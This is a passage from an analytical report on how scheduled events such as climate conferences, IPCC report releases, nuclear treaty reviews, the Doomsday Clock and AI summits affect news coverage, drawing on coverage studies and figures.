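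This limits how much attention a yearly conference can create in any one place. The meeting moves between regions, so a country can expect the extra coverage that comes with hosting once in several decades at most. In other years, its newspapers' climate coverage depends on what its own politicians are arguing about.

### Has repetition raised the baseline?

In 2009, the claim that repeated conferences raise the baseline level of coverage would have looked strong. During the 1990s, climate change accounted for about 0.2% or less of newspaper articles in most of the 27 countries. Between the late 1990s and 2006–2009, its share grew four- to eightfold in most of them, nearly threefold in India and more than sixteenfold in Indonesia.

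In most countries, coverage rose around the end of 2006 and stayed at the higher level until the end of 2009, rather than growing gradually with each conference. Governments had already held twelve yearly conferences by the end of 2006 without a comparable rise. The rise followed Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* and Nicholas Stern's report for the British government on the economics of climate change, and it came shortly before the IPCC released its fourth assessment. Governments also drafted most of the national climate laws then in existence from 2007 or 2008 onwards.

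Conferences may still have raised the baseline indirectly, by creating obligations that people then argued about at home. The 1997 conference produced the Kyoto Protocol. From 2001 to 2009, climate change averaged 0.91% of coverage in countries with Kyoto targets and 0.62% in countries without them. Australia, whose economy depended heavily on coal and other fossil fuels, had the highest share, at 1.4%. By contrast, countries that had suffered heavy losses from extreme weather had only about 15% more coverage than others in 2006–2009.

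Other factors could explain these differences. Countries with Kyoto targets are mostly rich, and their newspapers can afford more environmental reporters. Still, the pattern fits the finding from Australia and Germany that domestic politics drives coverage. It also suggests that a conference may affect attention longest when it requires governments to do something unpopular afterwards.

Coverage then stopped growing. *Climate change in news media across the globe* (Hase, Mahl and colleagues, 2021) found that attention in ten countries was considerable between 2006 and 2018 but no longer increasing. In MeCCO's ranking, 2011 to 2014 were all among the seven years with the least coverage, although a conference took place in each. Schäfer and colleagues suggested several reasons for a decline after Copenhagen, including frustration with the slow negotiations, the financial crisis and cuts in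 newsroom staff. Barkemeyer and colleagues provide some support for the economic explanation. They compared 113 newspapers in 41 countries in 2008 and found less climate coverage where unemployment trends were worse, but a comparison between countries in a single year cannot show that a recession causes coverage to fall.

Climate coverage reached a new high around the time of the school strikes and then the Glasgow conference, but it has fallen every year since 2021. It fell 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2025, leaving it 38% below the peak. Coverage in the first eight months of 2026 was another 25% lower than in the same months of 2025, according to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026). Shrinking newspapers cannot explain all of the decline, because climate change's share of articles on German news sites has also fallen by more than half since 2019.

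This counts against the simple form of the claim that repetition raises the baseline. Governments met every year from 2021 to 2025, yet coverage fell in each of the four years after Glasgow. If each conference added a little lasting attention, something else must have removed much more.

A weaker claim is that conferences keep attention from falling as far as it otherwise would. Coverage in 2025 was still higher than in any year from 2010 to 2018, but the comparison is shaky because MeCCO has added outlets over the years. Climate laws, worsening weather or the school strikes could also have kept coverage from falling further.

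The pattern within 2026 also fits poorly with the weaker claim. Coverage in the first five months was 35% lower than in 2025, according to MeCCO's *We live in troubled times* (2026). By August the monthly gap had shrunk to 2%. The conference was still three months away, but Europe had gone through a summer of record heat, drought and wildfires, and August coverage in the European Union was a third higher than a year earlier.

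## Why some IPCC reports made headlines and others did not

A climate conference takes place nearly every year, but the IPCC can go several years without a major report, and its reports differ widely in subject. The panel announces each release well in advance. If the date itself brought the coverage, every report should get roughly the same amount, but coverage has varied considerably.

### How the reports come out

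The three Working Group reports in each assessment come out one at a time, starting with physical science and ending with cutting emissions. A synthesis report follows some months later. Governments can also ask for special reports on a single subject, such as the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming.

Scientists spend about three years on a Working Group report, which can run to thousands of pages, and condense it into a summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line with the authors, often for a week or more, until nobody objects. (The International AI Safety Report has no such step, because its authors have the final say.) Governments take the reports seriously partly because every member state has approved them, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*. But the procedure also limits how much newsrooms can prepare, because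 the wording isn't final until shortly before the launch.

| Assessment | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 2 February 2007 | 6 April 2007 | 4 May 2007 | 17 November 2007 |
| Fifth | 27 September 2013 | 31 March 2014 | 13 April 2014 | 2 November 2014 |
| Sixth | 9 August 2021 | 28 February 2022 | 4 April 2022 | 20 March 2023 |

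The sixth assessment also included special reports on 1.5°C of warming (October 2018), land (August 2019) and the oceans and ice (September 2019). That makes seven main reports in nearly eight years. In German newspapers, an IPCC release raised climate coverage only in the week it came out and the week before. If that is typical, the seven reports directly raised coverage in about 14 of 400 weeks. Any larger effect would have to come from how campaigners, politicians and others used the reports afterwards.

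### The 2007 reports

The reports published between February and May 2007 contributed to a noticeable spike in newspaper coverage, particularly in Europe and North America, according to *Disaster, uncertainty, opportunity or risk?*. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because coverage had already risen sharply at the end of 2006, so editors were already interested in the subject.

Climate change nevertheless remained a small part of the news. Its share averaged less than 1% over the decade even in countries with Kyoto targets, so a newspaper could double its climate coverage for a week and still give the subject only about one article in 50.

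### Fading interest in 2013 and 2014

The fifth assessment allows a more careful comparison, because researchers followed coverage of all three Working Group reports in Britain and the United States. *Media coverage of UN climate science reports*, by the geographer Saffron O'Neill, summarises the study, in which she and her colleagues examined television, newspapers and Twitter. They measured how much coverage each report got and sorted it by "frame", meaning the storyline a journalist uses to explain why climate change might be a problem, who is responsible and what to do about it. They found ten frames, including disaster, uncertain science and economics.

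British television gave the reports almost five times as much coverage as American television. Newspapers and Twitter showed the same pattern. The release dates and the text were identical in both countries, so neither can explain the difference. Some of the television gap may come from differences in how much news the channels broadcast, but that would not explain the gap on Twitter.

In both countries and in all three media, the report on cutting emissions got far less coverage than the other two. O'Neill offers several possible reasons. It came out 13 days after the impacts report, and journalists may have felt "climate story fatigue". There was also less to photograph and no familiar storyline. Reporters had covered the physical science report largely as a political fight or an argument between experts about uncertain evidence, and the impacts report had floods and other disasters. The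 emissions report dealt with energy supplies and diet, which affect everyone, but journalists rarely presented it as relevant to everyone. The researchers found only one use of the health frame in all the news reports they studied.

If the emissions report got less attention because of fatigue, one released first, or a year after the others, should get as much attention as they did. If the subject was the reason, an emissions report would get less attention whenever it came out. The 2014 figures cannot show which explanation is right because the emissions report came last, as it did in 2007 and 2022.

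### What made 2018 different

News stories published in the first three days after the 2018 report on 1.5°C drew 1.76 million likes, comments and shares on social media. That was about six times the response to the land report in August 2019 (286,000) and nearly twice the response to the physical science report in August 2021 (985,000). Axios published these figures in *Internet response to dire UN climate report was muted vs. 2018*, using data from the analytics company NewsWhip.

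These figures measure what readers did with the stories, so a newspaper that ran ten articles nobody shared would barely affect them. There is also no baseline, such as the response to climate stories in an ordinary three days. A few articles can also account for much of the total. In 2021, three stories from the BBC, USA Today and the New York Times together drew 301,000 interactions, almost a third of all those NewsWhip counted. Two of the three had "code red for humanity" in the headline, a phrase from UN Secretary-General António Guterres's statement on the report.

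The 1.5°C report found that keeping warming to that level would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Headlines and placards soon turned this into twelve years to save the planet. The report had not found that disaster would strike in 2030, but the slogan gave the danger a memorable deadline. Governments had asked for the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and the IPCC had never assessed in such detail how a world 1.5°C warmer would differ from one 2°C warmer. The land report, by contrast, covered farming, forests, deserts and food, and no single number summed it up.

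Axios also mentions the youth climate movement, which the report's warnings about time running out helped to fuel. Greta Thunberg began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, less than two months before the report came out. The mass strikes came later, so they can hardly explain the response in the first three days. The movement was far larger in August 2019, just before its biggest global strikes, yet the land report drew the weakest response of the three. The 2018 report probably influenced the movement more than the movement influenced the report's coverage. If so, the report may have raised coverage well into 2019 through the strikes, which a three-day count would miss.

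Timing explains less. The land report came out on 8 August 2019 and the 2021 report on 9 August 2021, so the time of year cannot account for a threefold difference between them. A nearby conference does not seem to matter much either. The 1.5°C report came out eight weeks before a fairly technical COP in Katowice, Poland, whereas the 2021 report came out in the run-up to the much bigger one in Glasgow.

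Disasters around the release dates do not explain the differences in attention among the three reports either. Hurricane Michael hit Florida two days after the 2018 release. Western Europe had record heat in the two weeks before the land report. Floods killed more than 180 people in Germany in July 2021, and wildfires were burning in Greece when the physical science report appeared. If disasters drove attention, the 2021 report should probably have drawn the strongest response, but it drew little more than half the response of the 2018 report.

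Axios suggests two reasons for that drop: the shock of such reports may be wearing off, or the coverage may have been so alarming that it put people off. If the shock were wearing off steadily, the 2021 figure would be lower than the 2019 one, and it is not. That comparison is a little unfair, though, because the 2019 land report had a narrower subject. Social networks also change how prominently they show news, which could raise or lower every figure in a given year. Three reports are too few to separate these explanations reliably.

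### The war in Ukraine and the 2022 reports

In its report on climate impacts, released four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the IPCC estimated that more than three billion people lived in places highly vulnerable to climate change. A week earlier, one would have expected bad news on that scale to get wide coverage. People usually remember the report as having been pushed off the front pages by the war, but we can't know how much coverage it would have received in a quieter week.

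The report on cutting emissions followed on 4 April, as news outlets were covering the killing of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. Keating (2025), in *Media response to 2022 IPCC report suggests shift to ‘solutions-based reporting’*, describes a study by Wetts, Painter and Loy of how the media covered the report. The researchers searched more than 20 popular British and American news sites for articles published between 4 and 6 April and found 66, about three per site. James Painter told Keating that the sample was small largely because the media response had been muted. The study left out regional newspapers and local television sites because they had barely covered the report.

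The study mainly examined whether journalists repeated the messages the IPCC wanted them to. The researchers compiled 12 official messages from the press release, the press conference, the summary's headline statements and the IPCC's social media posts. They then recorded whether each article mentioned each message, and whether the message dominated the article, for instance by appearing in the headline or the first five sentences.

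The articles closely followed the IPCC's messages. Of the 66 articles, 70% mentioned that options exist to reduce emissions, 67% that the energy sector needs a major shift to renewables, and 63% that the world must cut fossil fuel use substantially. Just over half mentioned the need to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Messages about industry, cities, buildings and finance for poorer countries appeared least often. Painter attributed this to a lack of space and a preference for key findings and controversial topics. The IPCC therefore had considerable influence over what the articles said, but apparently little over how many were published.

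The IPCC's success in shaping the content of coverage may even have reduced the amount of it. Coverage of the 2014 emissions report had focused on settled science and political struggle, whereas the 2022 articles were mostly about solutions. Good news is harder to get published, since bad news was the most common news value in the page leads that Harcup and O'Neill examined. The 2022 articles also had little conflict. The researchers who studied them found no organised climate sceptics, and the IPCC was the source of 57% of the criticisms of particular solutions. Reporters looking for disagreement had to find it in the report, and more than a third of the articles raised concerns about carbon removal.

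Popular social media posts were gloomier than the report itself. The researchers also examined 56 of the most popular Facebook and Twitter posts about it. In 60% of them, they found themes that matched none of the messages from the IPCC or Guterres, and about half did not mention solutions. The posts focused on the dire threat, the need for urgent action and a sense of hopelessness. Because the sample included only popular posts, it does not show what most people wrote, but it suggests that readers, like editors, respond more to danger than to solutions.

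The IPCC's April 2022 emissions report got little coverage, and it is still unclear whether the war in Ukraine or the report's subject contributed more to this. The 2014 emissions report also got little coverage, with no comparable war that month, although Russia had annexed Crimea a few weeks earlier. The subject, or the report's place at the end of the sequence, is therefore a likelier cause than the war alone.

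### How well the three views explain the differences

The calendar view is right that a scheduled launch gets at least some coverage. Even the emissions report of April 2022 got about three articles per site among large news outlets, some of which employ climate reporters who would cover an IPCC launch almost regardless of its content. Outlets without such reporters often ran nothing. The calendar view cannot explain why one launch drew six times the response of another, or why British television gave the same launch so much more coverage than American television did.

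The shock view explains coverage less well, because disasters preceded both heavily and lightly covered reports. The shock that mattered most in 2022 was unrelated to the climate, and it reduced coverage. If only the biggest disasters matter, and only the 2021 floods came close to that scale, the 2021 report should have received more coverage than the 2018 one.

News value best explains which reports got the most coverage. The 1.5°C report had a clear number, bad news and a new question, while the emissions reports had few striking pictures and, by 2022, little conflict. But this explanation relies on hindsight. If the land report had been a sensation, we could have cited its focus on food as the reason. To explain differences between countries, we would also have to judge news value separately for each one, since the 2013 physical science report was presumably no less surprising in New York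 than in London.

### The timetable for the next reports

The next Working Group reports have no agreed dates, and the argument over them has become a news story with more conflict than most IPCC reports contain. When the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa broke up, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) gave readers a reason to care about the scheduling dispute by reporting that governments might have to plan their next steps without agreed findings on whether some warming is reversible.

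The climate calendar also drew attention to the dispute. Scientists working on the new reports published an open letter about the timelines and a shortage of money, and *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) covered the letter two days before the conference in Antalya opened. *À la Cop 31, les efforts climatique plient face au lobby* (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, 2026) reports that, at the conference, the governments that want more time asked for publication in 2029 and the French minister Monique Barbut called any attempt to sabotage the IPCC's work unacceptable. The Parties did not resolve the dispute there either.

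Delegates in Addis Ababa had reduced seven proposals to four, which Bomzan lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 2 months |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 5 months |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 3 months |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 months |

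Options 1 and 4 would have all three reports published before COP33 in November 2028, when governments finish the global stocktake, their review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Skea had warned that this would be possible only if governments settled the timetable by the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief. The IPCC asked delegates to keep 1 to 3 December free for an online session. Zambia thought poorer countries could take part on the faster schedule with safeguards such as avoiding overlapping reviews, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

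The fast options are attractive for news coverage because journalists at the conference could compare each government's record with findings it had approved weeks or months earlier, and a minister would have to respond. Under option 3, the emissions report would come out eight months after the stocktake, but countries are due to submit new climate pledges in 2030, and reporters could use those instead.

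The fast options also face the most competition from other news. Both would release the impacts report in July 2028, when Los Angeles hosts the Olympic Games, and the emissions report in the last two months before the American presidential election. If each release adds the same number of articles whenever it appears, the timing matters little and the choice only moves some coverage from 2028 to 2029. If editors tire of reports that come close together, the slower schedules should produce more articles in total.

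Any of the four would help test that. The gap between the impacts and emissions reports was four weeks in 2007, 13 days in 2014 and five weeks in 2022, and even the shortest option would be longer than all of these. If the emissions report then gets nearly as much coverage as the impacts report, fatigue was probably the main problem. If it lags as far behind as it did in 2014, its subject is the more likely cause.

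The IPCC's three reports due in 2027 offer an earlier test of news value. Two of them are manuals for measuring emissions and carbon removal, according to Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*, and few editors outside the specialist press are likely to cover them. The special report on cities, due early in the year, is a better candidate for coverage because it will be the first major IPCC report in about four years and its subject is one many readers know first-hand. Researchers can still score its news value before the launch, which is no longer possible for the 2018 report.

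## The Doomsday Clock compared with nuclear and pandemic review meetings

Governments also meet on a schedule to discuss nuclear weapons, biological weapons and pandemics, but few people outside those fields could say when. Each January, reporters attend a news conference where the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a small American non-profit, sets the Doomsday Clock. If a known date were enough to create attention, the official meetings should attract about as much as the Clock.

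### Three failed nuclear conferences

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 members, who review it every five years, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). In practice the intervals have varied, with meetings in spring 2015, in August 2022 after a pandemic delay, and from 27 April to 22 May 2026.

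All three conferences ended without an agreed document, for reasons Flatoff and Kimball (2026) explain in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In 2026 the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

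On the news-value view, a quarrel like that should attract reporters, and so should the earlier warning from the conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, that another failure might destroy the treaty's credibility. But the evidence on coverage of these conferences is much weaker than the evidence on coverage of climate conferences. Lowry, in *Nuclear powers sanctioned*, an opinion article for the British left-wing newspaper the *Morning Star*, complained that one of them was ending with "scant media coverage", which is a campaigner's impression rather than a count. Grossman, in *Why is there more media talk about using nuclear weapons*, reports that campaigners for a different agreement, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, say the American media act as if it "does not exist".

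Academic studies have looked at related questions, but they don't show whether review conferences draw public attention to nuclear risk. Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, analysed governments' speeches at the conferences to see whether their positions were drifting apart. Guo, Duan and Yang studied 2,868 articles about the war in Ukraine from an American, a British and a Chinese newspaper, published between February 2022 and January 2023. The *New York Times* published 1,619 of them, or about 31 a week. The 2022 review conference took place during that period, so a *Times* reader could have learned a lot about the war during the conference without hearing that the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was under review.

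The way the conferences work probably limits press coverage. They do not usually draw prominent political leaders, whose absence was even more noticeable in 2026, according to Elbahtimy (2026) in *The 2026 NPT Review Conference*. Viet also decided not to put the final draft to the conference once he saw that it would fail, and told reporters that no state had blocked consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) praises his handling of the process and says he chose not to force governments into a public confrontation. That may have been good diplomacy, but it left reporters with no confrontation to cover. Viet spoke to the press at nine on a Friday evening (UN Geneva, 2026), when many newspapers would have had little time to do more than report the failure.

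A successful conference can be more dramatic. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) recalls spontaneous applause in the hall in 2010, the last time the members agreed on a substantive document.

Interest also depends on where the newspaper is. Kobayashi (2022), in *NPT Review Conference 2022*, began a series on that year's breakdown four days after the conference closed. The series ran on a news site in Hiroshima, where the 1945 atomic bombing gives people a particular reason to follow nuclear diplomacy.

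### Biological weapons and pandemics

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons. Its members hold a review conference in Geneva roughly every five years. They held the ninth in late 2022 and must hold the tenth by 2027.

The fifth conference would be a good test of the shock view. It opened in November 2001, just after letters containing anthrax had killed several people in the United States. It broke off on its last day, when the United States asked the other members to abandon talks, begun in 1995, on an inspection system. The 2006 conference followed no comparable attack and ended in agreement. Researchers could count articles about both in the same newspapers. If the 2001 conference got little more coverage than the 2006 one, that would suggest that even a shock and a quarrel add little coverage for a meeting in an obscure field. The 2016 conference is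 a poorer comparison because it opened the day before an American presidential election.

The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), has met nearly every year since 1948, so it is older than the COP and just as regular. Most of its work concerns budgets and long-running health programmes, but COVID-19 made its May 2020 meeting newsworthy. The assembly met online during the first wave. China's president, Xi Jinping, addressed the opening, and the American president, Donald Trump, threatened to cut off funding to the WHO permanently.

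DeLeo and colleagues counted *New York Times* stories by quarter, so their data cannot separate the effect of the Assembly's week in May from the rest of that quarter's pandemic news. Researchers would need weekly counts of articles that name the Assembly, including from years before 2020.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board is the most similar of these bodies to the new AI panels. The WHO and the World Bank set it up in 2018 as an independent group of experts to assess how well the world was prepared for health emergencies. Its first report, published on 18 September 2019, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. Fifteen weeks later, Chinese officials reported the first cluster of COVID-19 infections.

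The report had several things editors like, including bad news and a large number. It came out just before the UN General Assembly, when world leaders gather in New York. But other organisations had planned around the same gathering. The global climate strike took place two days after the report, and the IPCC released its oceans report a week after it. Timing a report to reach leaders can make it harder to reach the public, since campaigns on other risks will choose the same week.

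After the pandemic began, journalists returned to the report as a warning that governments had neglected. That fits Kingdon's view that a shock gives force to evidence experts have already collected. Anyone measuring the report's impact should therefore count articles from September 2019 separately from those of 2020, to avoid attributing attention caused by the pandemic to the report's scheduled release.

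### How the Clock acquired a date

The Doomsday Clock began as a magazine cover that the artist Martyl Langsdorf designed in 1947 for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She set it at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The magazine first moved the hand in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

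The *Bulletin*'s editor originally decided when to move the hand. Its Science and Security Board now decides, in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Since 2007, the Science and Security Board has considered climate change as well as nuclear weapons.

UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) says the *Bulletin* has set the Clock every year since 1947, but the hand moved irregularly for most of that time. The *Bulletin* moved it 17 times between 1949 and 2002, often in response to recent events such as India's nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998. It made no change between 1953 and 1960. Since 2007 it has moved the hand ten times, always in January. The Clock therefore began mainly as a response to sudden events and has become a scheduled event.

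The regular date also produces dull years, which the calendar view needs for a fair test:

| January announcement | Setting | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes closer |
| 2016 | 3 minutes | None |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | 30 seconds closer |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | 30 seconds closer |
| 2019 | 2 minutes | None |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | 20 seconds closer |
| 2021 and 2022 | 100 seconds | None |
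| 2023 | 90 seconds | 10 seconds closer |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | None |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | 1 second closer |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | 4 seconds closer |

### The January announcement

The *Bulletin* designs the announcement for reporters. In 2026 its experts unveiled a model of the clock face in Washington, with an initial demonstration on Friday 23 January and the result announced the following Tuesday (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026). The Associated Press therefore had a picture of the new time four days before the announcement.

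Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who now co-chairs the UN AI panel, also took part, telling an online briefing that technology from social media to generative AI had created an "information Armageddon" (Dunham, *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever*, Reuters).

Some coverage came before the announcement, as the calendar view predicts. In early January, a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed readers to a Bloomberg column about the Clock that Andreas Kluth wrote as the announcement approached. One column is weak evidence of a general rise in coverage.

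Announcing in January has a disadvantage because every fourth year the announcement comes soon after an American presidential inauguration. In 2025 it came eight days after Trump's, and an opinion article in Common Dreams said the one-second move had landed "like a damp squib" in a news cycle full of Trump. The *Bulletin* could avoid this by choosing another month, but the Clock would lose its association with the new year.

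Most of the other evidence that the Clock attracts attention comes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It says that people flood it with questions whenever it resets the hand and that the Clock draws more daily visitors to its website than any other feature. It also lists press mentions of each year's announcement, and the 2025 list includes Semafor and the *South China Morning Post*. These lists show that the press in several countries covers the Clock, but not how many articles would have dealt with nuclear war or climate change without it.

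A better test could use the twelve announcements in the table. Researchers could compare news coverage and Google searches for the Clock in the five years when the hand stayed in place with the seven years when it moved. If the unchanged years drew nearly as much attention, the date and the ceremony would explain most of it. If attention rose with the size of the move, editors would be responding to the change. Researchers could also measure how much searches for "nuclear war" rise along with searches for "Doomsday Clock", to see whether the Clock draws attention to the danger as well as to itself.

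### AI on the Clock

By 2019 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed AI among several "disruptive technologies" that worsened the danger from nuclear weapons and climate change. Its 2026 statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, goes further, warning that AI could help someone design pathogens that humans have no effective defence against. The statement also notes that the United States, Russia and China are building AI into their armed forces, and asks them to discuss guidelines for its use in nuclear command systems. A longer section, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), begins with AI and the public debate over language models' accuracy.

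That gives AI a place in an established yearly news event, but reporters decide how much to say about it. According to AllSides, a site that compares the political slant of news outlets, left-leaning outlets such as NPR tended to highlight climate change when the Clock moved in 2025. Reuters and the *New York Post* concentrated on the war in Ukraine and mentioned AI mainly as a battlefield technology. Clock articles may therefore include almost nothing about the AI risks in the statement. A study of AI coverage should count only those that discuss AI, because each January's figure will otherwise include stories about Ukraine or climate change.

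### Scoring the Clock and a treaty conference

The news-value scores below rely on later accounts for some answers, so they only illustrate how the method works.

| Feature | Clock, January 2026 | NPT conference, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0: another move towards midnight would have surprised few | 0: two failures in a row had made a third likely |
| Conflict | 0: critics mock the Clock but do not try to stop it | 1: the United States and Iran were at odds |
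| Bad news | 1: the danger had grown | 0: the planned result was a joint document |
| Magnitude | 1: the statement gives figures for heat deaths and flood victims | 0: no comparable figure |
| Famous people | 0: Ressa is not a household name everywhere | 0: few readers could name a participant |
| Images | 1: the clock face | 0: mostly speeches |
| Follow-up | 1: nuclear, climate or AI risks are nearly always in the news | 1: Iran's nuclear programme |
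| Exclusivity | 0: no known leak or exclusive interview | 1: Viet's interview with *Arms Control Today* |
| Clear result | 1: one number | 1: agreement or no agreement |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

The difference is surprisingly small. Two of the points are doubtful, because the Clock's casualty figures are deep in its statement and *Arms Control Today* is a specialist magazine. Without them, the totals would be 4 and 3. If Lowry's complaint about scant coverage also applied to 2026, scoring every feature equally leaves out something important.

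The missing feature may be timing at the scale of days and hours rather than the yearly calendar. The *Bulletin* provides a picture and a number on the same morning, and a reporter can finish the story by lunchtime. The NPT conference spread its disputes over four weeks, and many of them concerned the wording of paragraphs. Reporters knew which month to cover but not which day would bring important news.

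This supports a modest version of the calendar view, in which announcing news at a set hour attracts more attention than holding an event in a predictable year. Climate conferences are an exception, since they raise coverage even though they last two weeks and often overrun. But they usually bring national leaders to the opening, which gives reporters an early story.

### Is the Clock arbitrary?

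Critics object that the Clock measures nothing. The *Bulletin* publishes reasons for each setting but no formula for turning them into seconds. Mediaite's opinion article *Stop Taking the ‘Doomsday Clock’ Seriously* compares it to Punxsutawney Phil, the groundhog that supposedly forecasts the end of winter. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that the Clock was further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer 2007. The hand did not move during the crisis, according to Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock*.

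The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* accuses the *Bulletin* of routinely blaming Trump's policies for instability. The researcher Anders Sandberg has argued that combining so many threats in one clock may leave people feeling powerless against all of them.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* responds that the Clock is a metaphor and a reminder of dangers that people must address, and was never meant to be a measuring instrument. The *Bulletin*'s president, Alexandra Bell, describes it as a communication tool (Rogers, 2026, *Doomsday Clock 2026*). An early editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, said the Clock should reflect basic changes in a continuous danger, not the ups and downs of international politics.

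That answers Pinker's example fairly well, since the missile crisis lasted 13 days and the following year the two superpowers signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. It does less to justify the small recent moves. A change from 90 seconds to 89 looks like a precise measurement, but few people would call one second a basic change in the level of danger. That precision also makes the Clock easy to report. If the *Bulletin* announced only that the world remained in great danger, it would avoid the objection that its number is arbitrary, but reporters would have no new number to put in a headline.

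The Clock's yearly repetition is a separate problem. The journalist Michael Lemonick wrote in 2016 that he rolled his eyes whenever "Doomsday Clock time" came around, according to an article reproduced on techyes. He mainly objected that the Clock gauges nothing measurable, but each annual announcement gives people like him a reason to repeat that criticism.

The Clock's design makes repetition worse, because a hand that starts close to midnight has little room to move. The *Bulletin* moved the hand 30 seconds closer in 2018 but only one second closer in 2025. The 2025 statement tried to deal with this by saying that even one second should be taken as a sign of extreme danger. If so, readers learn very little from the size of a move, and the announcement depends more on being able to call each setting the closest ever, as the *Bulletin* could in 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026. Common Dreams made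 almost the opposite complaint to Mediaite's, arguing that the tiny move in 2025 hid a statement full of dire warnings.

Moving the hand away from midnight would restore some surprise. The *Bulletin* has done this eight times, most recently in 2010, but doing it just to revive interest would be dishonest.

### What regularity achieves by itself

The treaty meetings suggest that a regular date can sustain official attention without much public attention. Diplomats from 130 countries spent four weeks at the 2026 NPT conference, although the previous two had failed. Members have already agreed to a preparatory meeting in 2028 and another review conference in 2031. The meetings also support a small group of specialists who know the treaty's history and can explain a new dispute quickly. *Arms Control Today* covered the 2026 conference in detail, and Elbahtimy wrote about it from New York.

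That expertise may help produce coverage after a shock, when general reporters need sources, but it may do little in ordinary years. Lowry's complaint, if typical, suggests that newspapers can ignore a scheduled meeting even when the subject is nuclear war.

A standing calendar can also help governments finish work after public attention fades. Governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty in December 2021, after COVID-19 had made its purpose obvious. The emergency had long been off the front pages by May 2025, when health ministers adopted an agreement at the World Health Assembly's yearly meeting.

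## AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

Unlike the World Health Assembly, the AI summits continue only as long as governments offer to host them, and each host has chosen its own guests and subject. They could still give newspapers a regular reason to write about the risks of AI if they continue and keep dealing with risk.

### The first summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several leading figures in AI development signed it. The following month Rishi Sunak announced an international summit for November and said he wanted Britain to become the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI policy.

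The first COP met years after alarm over the climate had faded, but Sunak's summit came only five months after the extinction statement, while interest was still high. This is one reason it is hard to tell how much attention the summit added.

Sunak apparently meant the Bletchley Park summit to draw attention to the rapid development of AI and its safety risks. This second-hand account of his motives comes from a June 2025 discussion paper by Swiss officials who hoped to host a later summit. The paper is included in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of documents from UVEK, the Swiss ministry responsible for the environment and communications. If the officials were right, the summit was a more deliberate bid for public attention than the regular report that came out of it.

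The summit gave reporters a lot to cover. It met at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. Elon Musk and the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, attended, King Charles sent a video message, and China accepted its invitation.

*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the four risks that delegates discussed at Bletchley Park. These were misuse by groups such as terrorists, abilities that developers had not foreseen, AI systems that escape human control, and the harm AI could do as it spreads through society, such as discrimination or lost jobs. No later summit has given its whole programme to risk.

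Frank thought that the summit had pushed long-term risks to the front of the debate about AI safety. The delegates regarded current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and saw no existential risk in them, so much of the conflict came from people outside. Many campaigners thought that a summit about the most advanced models served the big companies and distracted from harm that AI was already doing. Most of the civil society groups in town met at the British Library because the organisers had not invited them. Harris took up their criticism in a speech at the American embassy on the first day, when she asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly person to lose health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

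### What the article counts show

Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, collected 24,827 English-language articles that 703 outlets published between January 2018 and 18 November 2023. They grouped similar articles with software and assigned each group a topic by hand. About 16% of the articles dealt with regulation and security.

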